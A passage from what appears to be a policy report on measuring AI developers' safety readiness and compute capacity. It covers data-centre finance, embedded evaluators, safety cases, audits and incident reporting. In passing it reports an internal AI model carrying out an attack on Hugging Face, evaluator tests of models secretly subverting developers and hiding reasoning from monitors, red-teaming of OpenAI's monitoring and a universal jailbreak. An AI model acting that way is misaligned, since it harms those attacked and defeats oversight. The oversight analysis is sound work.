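The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is −0.8. But with only four companies, a correlation at least this negative would arise by chance one time in six. Including Mistral and Z.ai would weaken or even reverse the correlation, because both earn far less than the other four and scored worse.

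Nine companies are too few to establish whether wealthier AI companies are safer. If researchers found a correlation of 0.5 between wealth and safety scores across all nine, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.25 to 0.87, so the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to very strong. The true correlation would have to be about 0.8 for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

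The result would also depend on whose money researchers counted. Alphabet's revenue comes mostly from advertising, and Google DeepMind receives only what Alphabet decides to give it. xAI looks much larger if researchers include Elon Musk's other companies, as the state laws would.

Money makes some safety work possible, such as OpenAI's expensive search for past incidents. But OpenAI reportedly refused its Superalignment team's requests for chips while buying increasing amounts of computing power for other work. A company's safety budget would be a better proxy for safety than its revenue, though companies could inflate the budget more easily.

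### Abilene: a site that changed tenants

Spending plans should be a better guide to computing capacity, because capital spending buys chips and buildings. Abilene, Texas, shows why the plans can still mislead. It is the main site of Stargate, the data centre programme that President Trump announced in January 2025. The developer Crusoe is building eight data centre buildings there for Oracle, which supplies the computing to OpenAI. The buildings should have a total capacity of about 1.2 GW.

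OpenAI and Oracle had planned to lease another 600 megawatts next door. In March 2026 they dropped the plan after talks "dragged over financing and OpenAI's changing needs", according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). OpenAI's head of computing infrastructure, Sachin Katti, said the company had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere.

Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* cites a third explanation, that power for the expansion would not be ready for about a year, by which time Nvidia would be selling a better generation of chips. The three explanations could all be true, since lenders have less reason to finance equipment that will be outdated by the time it is switched on.

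Oracle called the reports "false and incorrect", but its statement addressed the existing buildings and its wider agreement to supply OpenAI with 4.5 GW, not whether the two companies had dropped the expansion. The expansion did end, but the companies had never signed the lease, and the eight buildings went ahead.

Financing mattered partly because of the sums involved. OpenAI has described Stargate as a $500 billion programme for 10 GW, or about $50 million per megawatt. At that rate, 600 megawatts would cost $30 billion. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the vacant space, reportedly to keep out its rival AMD. The deposit was 0.5% of the $30 billion. Because it came from a chip supplier that wanted a customer, it was weak evidence that anyone needed the computing.

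Three weeks after the plan collapsed, Crusoe announced that it would build two data centre buildings for Microsoft on the site, with a 900-megawatt power plant. O'Brien (2026), in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*, puts the whole complex at ten buildings and 2.1 GW. A forecast of American capacity that included the expansion may therefore prove right, even though a forecast of OpenAI's capacity at Abilene that included it would be wrong. In Britain, by contrast, no replacement for Microsoft at Loughton had publicly come forward by October.

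### Microsoft's frozen sites

A year earlier, Microsoft had frozen an estimated 1.5 GW of its own projects due to open in 2025 and 2026, according to *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin, 2025). The research indicated that the sites had power and all the necessary approvals. Photographs showed slight progress on groundwork, but Microsoft had stopped putting up the buildings and had delayed or cancelled orders for cooling and electrical equipment.

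These projects would have passed most tests of whether a data centre will open on time. They seem to have had a wealthy owner and the land, power and permits that SemiAnalysis later treated as signs of lower risk. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis concluded that Microsoft had slowed down deliberately. Counting permits or cash cannot reveal such a decision in advance, although satellite images can show its effects within months.

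Microsoft had also dropped plans to rent more than 2 GW of data centre space, for which it had signed only non-binding letters of intent. In 2023 and early 2024, these letters had kept the space off the market while Microsoft decided what it wanted. Anyone who counted them as future capacity would have overestimated Microsoft's plans and underestimated how much space was available to its competitors.

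Microsoft may have had reasons for the freeze that outsiders did not know. By March 2026 it was expanding again at Abilene, so the freeze was also a poor guide to its plans a year later.

### What the price of debt showed

Lenders have a strong reason to judge a company carefully, because they lose money if it fails and gain nothing extra if it does better than expected. They can also buy insurance against default, called a credit default swap. A rough formula converts its price into a yearly chance of default:

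yearly chance of default ≈ yearly price ÷ (1 − share of the debt that lenders would recover)

In December 2025, five-year insurance on Oracle's debt cost more than 1.2% of the insured amount per year, the highest price since 2009. If lenders recover 40% of their money after a default, as is usually assumed, this price implies a default risk of about 2% a year, or 10% over five years. Tom's Hardware reported in March that Oracle had more than $100 billion of debt and was spending more cash than it brought in.

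CoreWeave looked much riskier than Oracle. In May 2025 it sold five-year bonds that paid 9.25% interest, roughly 5 percentage points more than the US government was paying. The same formula gives about an 8% chance of default each year, or 35% over five years. The estimates for both companies are probably too high, because investors demand extra payment for taking risks, and some of them bought insurance against an Oracle default as a general bet against the AI boom.

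The Oracle price gave some warning. It rose about three months before the Abilene expansion collapsed, partly over financing, though the eight original buildings continued as planned. But this is a single case, and investors were judging the whole company, so an analyst could not have told from the price which site was in trouble.

A company can repay its lenders on time even if its data centres open years late. If CoreWeave went bankrupt, a new owner could keep its chips running. Debt prices are therefore a better guide to whether a builder can finance its next project than to how much computing capacity it already has.

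### When a valuation rests on the promise it supports

Market value is a weaker sign than the price of debt. Suppose a data centre company's existing business is worth $10 billion, but investors value the company at $40 billion because a customer has promised to rent a campus that it has yet to build. Three-quarters of that valuation depends on the campus being built, so the valuation doesn't prove that the company can afford to build it. If the customer leaves, the company loses most of its value just when it needs money to find another customer. Similarly, a valuation of Nscale that assumed the Loughton contract would not have been evidence that Nscale could deliver it.

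Oracle and OpenAI depend on each other in a similar way. Oracle borrows to build data centres because OpenAI has promised to rent them. OpenAI can pay only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep funding it, and investors value OpenAI partly for what they expect it to do with the new computing capacity. Oracle's contracts, OpenAI's valuation and Nvidia's expected chip sales all rest largely on the same promise, so an analyst shouldn't count them as three independent pieces of evidence that the data centres will open.

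The promise could still be kept. Customers use OpenAI's products, and Oracle had two buildings running at Abilene by March 2026. To avoid counting the promise more than once, an analyst could value each company without the disputed contract and check whether that company could still afford to build.

### The biggest spenders still build the most

Despite these failures, large budgets are a fairly good guide to who will have computing capacity. The biggest sites in Epoch AI's database serve companies such as Amazon, OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft, which all spend or raise very large sums. BloombergNEF's estimates suggest that the four largest builders finish a data centre about three years faster than other developers.

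Microsoft's freeze looks smaller when compared with the rest of its plans. Patel and colleagues estimated that the company still had binding contracts to rent about 5 GW of capacity due to open between 2025 and 2028. It had taken more than 60% of all newly leased data centre space between the start of 2023 and mid-2024. Because of the freeze, a forecast of Microsoft's 2026 capacity was too high, but the conclusion that Microsoft was one of the largest builders would still have held.

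Budgets are less useful for predicting how much computing a company will add in a particular year. At Stargate's $50 million per megawatt, Meta's $145 billion would pay for

$145 billion ÷ $50 million = 2,900 MW

This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because part of the budget goes to ordinary servers and part to sites that will open in later years. The $145 billion was also the top of Meta's planned range. Spending in audited accounts is firmer evidence than a plan, but it shows only what a company paid, not whether the equipment is running.

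A company's global budget also doesn't show where the money will be spent. Microsoft's frozen projects were spread across several countries, and so are its remaining ones. A government that wants to know how much of the money will become computing capacity within its borders needs the contracts and construction records for individual sites.

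## What would measure readiness and capacity more directly?

The most direct way to measure readiness or capacity is to inspect a system or facility rather than rely on what its owner has published about it. For example, an outsider can test whether a developer's monitoring catches a misbehaving agent, or read a data centre's electricity meter. Such checks cost more than reading documents and usually need the owner's permission, so they are much rarer.

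### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to staff and systems that the public never sees. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord. The accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

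Anthropic announced its first full arrangement on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' design. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR may say publicly that a redaction goes too far.

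Anthropic's other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is probably that a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

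OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four evaluators:

| Evaluator | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI approves in advance which staff it may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
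| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | No publishing of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit.

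This is well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the projects in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

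The limit on Transluce could matter a great deal, because an internal research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed a dangerous behavior in a similar model, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

Apollo faces a different restriction. It cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can verify it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so, which gives readers only a hint. Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In the autumn OpenAI fired three people for mishandling sensitive information, and two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this.

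There is already some evidence that outside testers find vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new ones. Their test is much closer to a measurement of readiness than anything in the AI Safety Index, because it tested the kind of safeguard that OpenAI had left off before the Hugging Face attack.

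Investigators learn less from shorter visits. Those who investigated that attack had six days to review so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers" (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)). A longer visit would not solve every problem, because, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, it is very difficult to make test results informative about settings other than the one tested.

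### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with one main claim, divides that into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Apollo's work at OpenAI has a similar structure, with four claims to test:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning working against their developers' controls.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
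3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

Setting out the argument this way shows critics where to attack it. If the fourth claim is false, the third loses most of its support, because OpenAI might have missed the attempts. It also shows how doubts add up. Someone who gives each claim an independent 90% chance of being true should give all four together only about a 66% chance (0.9⁴).

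OpenAI says that it writes safety cases, and Anthropic publishes risk reports that make similar arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows what an outside check can add to one of these reports, which assesses the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the work people give it. METR read an unredacted copy, so it could also comment on what Anthropic had cut from the public version. It found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. METR reviewed both the first version, which Anthropic sent in February, and the revision it sent in March.

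Safety cases come from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where they have sometimes failed badly. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case was only about a year old. In 2009, an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, largely because the people responsible had assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. An AI developer that writes a safety case for a model it already wants to release will also be tempted to assume the model is safe.

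### Yearly audits and a register of auditors

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, whereas embedded evaluation is voluntary. The auditor must be technically competent in frontier model safety. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, the auditor cannot have any financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

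The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain each failure and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report. According to Skadden, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million penalty is roughly 0.02% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue of about $13 billion, so bad publicity will probably deter a company that size more than the fine.

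Skadden writes that the audit covers the developer's obligations under the act and its internal controls, while DLA Piper (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks. Either way, much of the audit compares a company's conduct with a framework that the company wrote. A developer with ambitious promises could therefore fail while one with modest promises passes easily. This gives every developer a reason to make its promises vaguer before 2028.

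The audits should still reveal things that current grades leave out. The Future of Life Institute could not assess how developers protect their unreleased model weights. The framework must describe those protections, and an auditor with access to the company could check whether they exist. Skadden suggests that developers consider a trial audit first, which would help them fix real problems but also teach them what auditors look for.

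Ramos reported that California Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, one creating a state register of AI auditors and the other setting up a framework for independent audits. An earlier version of the register bill, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), set minimum standards for audits required by other state laws. But neither California's frontier AI law nor New York's requires audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Unless the final text of the register law is broader, the register may have little effect on frontier developers at first.

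A March 2026 draft of the bill also banned conflicts of interest and provided for reports of auditors' misconduct, according to AGORA's machine-written summary, *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. A register with such rules could stop a discredited auditor from quietly finding new clients, but it would be much less useful for judging whether the remaining auditors are competent.

### How quickly a developer notices and reports

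The time a developer takes to find an incident and tell the victim is one of the few measures of readiness that has simple units, such as hours or days. State laws now limit part of this time. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California gives them 15 days. Illinois shortens the limit to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

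In Illinois, the period for reporting an incident begins only when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that one happened. A company that takes three months to notice a break-in and three days to report it has met the deadline. Regulators would learn more if companies also had to report when each incident began.

Planted incidents would help with the harder problem of break-ins that nobody finds. An outsider could stage harmless escapes from a test environment without warning the monitoring team, then record how many the team catches and how fast. The share caught gives a rough estimate of what the company is missing:

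estimated real incidents = real incidents found ÷ share of planted incidents caught

If the team catches 16 of 20 planted incidents (80%) and has found 8 real ones, the best estimate is 10 real incidents in total. With only 20 trials, the true catch rate could be from about 56% to 94%, so the total could plausibly be as high as 14. The method also assumes that planted incidents are as easy to spot as real ones, which would not be true for a model that hides what it does. The closest example so far is METR and Redwood's three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring.

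A lawsuit could also reveal records that a company would rather keep private. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, but the case may reveal dated internal logs if it goes ahead.

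### Emergency exercises for governments

Governments can rehearse an AI emergency as they rehearse floods and epidemics. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an invented crisis as it unfolds. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held a four-hour tabletop exercise in which more than 50 experts from government and industry responded to a simulated security incident involving AI. This exercise and a later one informed a January 2025 playbook on what information companies and agencies should share. The playbook offers guidance but does not assess how well the participants did.

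Public health offers a better example of published results. Over three days in October 2016, about 950 people from British ministries, health services and local emergency bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for such a pandemic, and that social care was a particular weakness. Three years later, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United Kingdom second in the world.

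The exercise found a problem that the index missed, but it did not solve it. Many of its recommendations were still unfinished when COVID-19 arrived, and the government published the report only in October 2020, after a newspaper obtained it. The scenario was also narrow, because it tested plans for influenza and paid little attention to stopping the disease from spreading. An AI exercise could fail in the same ways, and officials will look better prepared than they are if they know the script in advance.

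Some useful drills would be very cheap. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's warning took nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. Any government could test how it handles such warnings by sending an unannounced, realistic report to its own public email address and timing how long the report takes to reach someone who can disconnect the affected system.

### Inspecting sites and reading meters

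A government could measure how much compute it has by sending inspectors to data centres. Satellite images have revealed gaps between company announcements and visible activity at data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but they cannot show the chips inside.

An inspector could check a company's claimed capacity by testing a random sample of its servers. Suppose a company says that a hall contains 10,000 working servers, and the inspector picks 100 at random and makes each run a demanding calculation. If all 100 pass, the inspector can be about 95% confident that no more than 3% of the servers are fake or broken (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The inspector has to choose the servers, because the company could otherwise present the same good ones every time. The test also would not establish whether the servers will still be there next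 month.

Electricity meters work continuously. If a data centre uses 36,000 megawatt-hours in a 30-day month, its average load is

36,000 MWh ÷ 720 hours = 50 MW

If a utility's meter shows a data centre drawing 50 megawatts, and cooling and other equipment add 40% to the power that the computers draw, the computers use about 36 megawatts. The reading would show that a site announced at 100 megawatts was not yet running at full load. It would not show which chips the site used, which can change the amount of computing per megawatt severalfold, or whether they were doing anything useful. The meter also misses power that a data centre generates for itself, and about half of the data centre capacity planned in Texas would generate its own power.

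Some analysts already combine these records. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks more than 5,000 data centres using permits, utility filings and power data from freedom-of-information requests. It also compares the megawatts each large operator promised with what it delivered every quarter. This is close to what governments need, although the description comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells the model.

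Chip delivery records would provide information that meters miss, because manufacturers know which models they shipped and to whom. SemiAnalysis estimates shipments and compares them with the space and power available for the chips. A national register of deliveries would be more reliable than such estimates if buyers also reported resales and moves. Without those reports, it would count chips that are in a warehouse waiting for power or have since been smuggled abroad.

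### Payments by milestone and deposits for the grid

A promise can be more informative if whoever makes it is paid only after making progress, or risks losing money by failing to deliver. A government that helps fund a data centre could pay in stages, for example when the site first has power and again when the chips pass a test. A developer that never builds would then receive nothing, and the payment records would also show how far the project had progressed.

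The United States used this method for chip factories under its CHIPS Act, paying out grants as companies reached agreed milestones. In August 2025, however, the government exchanged the unpaid part of Intel's support for shares in the company, and the new terms removed Intel's earlier project milestones. After such a change, payments are no longer evidence of construction progress.

With deposits, by contrast, the developer pays first. Texas's 2025 law SB 6 requires new electricity users of 75 megawatts or more to pay at least $100,000 for a connection study, show that they control their site, and disclose whether they have made a similar request elsewhere in the state. The disclosure requirement should expose some duplicate applications, but not those that a developer files in another state.

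The Texas queue still grew during 2026 despite these rules. One likely reason is that the minimum fee is tiny for a big project. For a 500-megawatt project, it comes to $200 per megawatt, less than a thousandth of the lowest charge Britain's regulator has proposed.

A landowner with a 10% chance of selling a place in the queue for $5 million expects to gain $500,000, so paying $100,000 for that chance is a good bet. (The sale price and the odds are invented.) A deposit of $10,000 per megawatt, lost if the project failed, would put $5 million at risk on the same 500 megawatts and make it a very bad bet. But large deposits favour rich companies over serious newcomers, and a rich company can still pay for a place and later change its mind, as Microsoft did with sites that already had power.

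### When a certificate becomes another proxy

The main objection to all these checks is that people will soon treat the certificate as the goal. A company that needs a clean audit may look for a lenient auditor, and customers who see the certificate may stop asking what it covered.

A statement that a model was tested can be true even if the testers did not confirm the safeguards that customers got, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across different kinds of requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards.

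Yearly audits have the same weakness, since a developer may release several models between audits. A certificate would mislead less if it named the exact version and date, and lapsed whenever the developer made a major change.

Payment is a harder problem. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a partnership with Accenture the previous December, under which about 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Claude. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture could still do honest work, but it has a lot to lose by embarrassing Anthropic.

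Good evidence on this comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Factories there had to pay auditors to measure their pollution. They chose the auditors themselves, and the auditors often reported that a dirty plant met the legal limit. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

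AI audits could copy this design. Illinois already allows its agency to charge large developers for the cost of running the law, and a similar fee could pay state-assigned auditors. The main difficulty is repeating the measurements. Anyone with the right equipment can sample a chimney again, but a second evaluator would need the same access to a developer's systems as the first.

Non-profit evaluators avoid part of the problem by using their own funding, but they still depend on the companies for access. A company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluator back.

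### Cost and confidentiality

Deep checks are expensive, but large developers can easily afford them. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year (an invented figure), a team of six costs $3 million. That is 0.6% of the $500 million in revenue at which the state laws apply their strictest duties, and about what OpenAI was spending every six days to search its records for past incidents. Finding evaluators is harder, since METR is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other organisations have its experience.

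Confidentiality is the stronger objection. Developers fear that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Negotiators discussed having company staff watch evaluators work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The first would discourage employees from speaking freely, and the second would worsen the shortage of evaluators.

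Evaluators can offer other protections. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits access to the strictest level even among its own staff. METR's team embedded at Anthropic does not share what it learns with colleagues who work with the company on other projects. These measures reduce the risk of a leak, but they do not determine what can be made public. Details of how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

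OpenAI has agreed not to ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. A regulator with the power to read the unredacted report would be a stronger safeguard, because it could check whether a company was using redactions to hide unfavourable findings.
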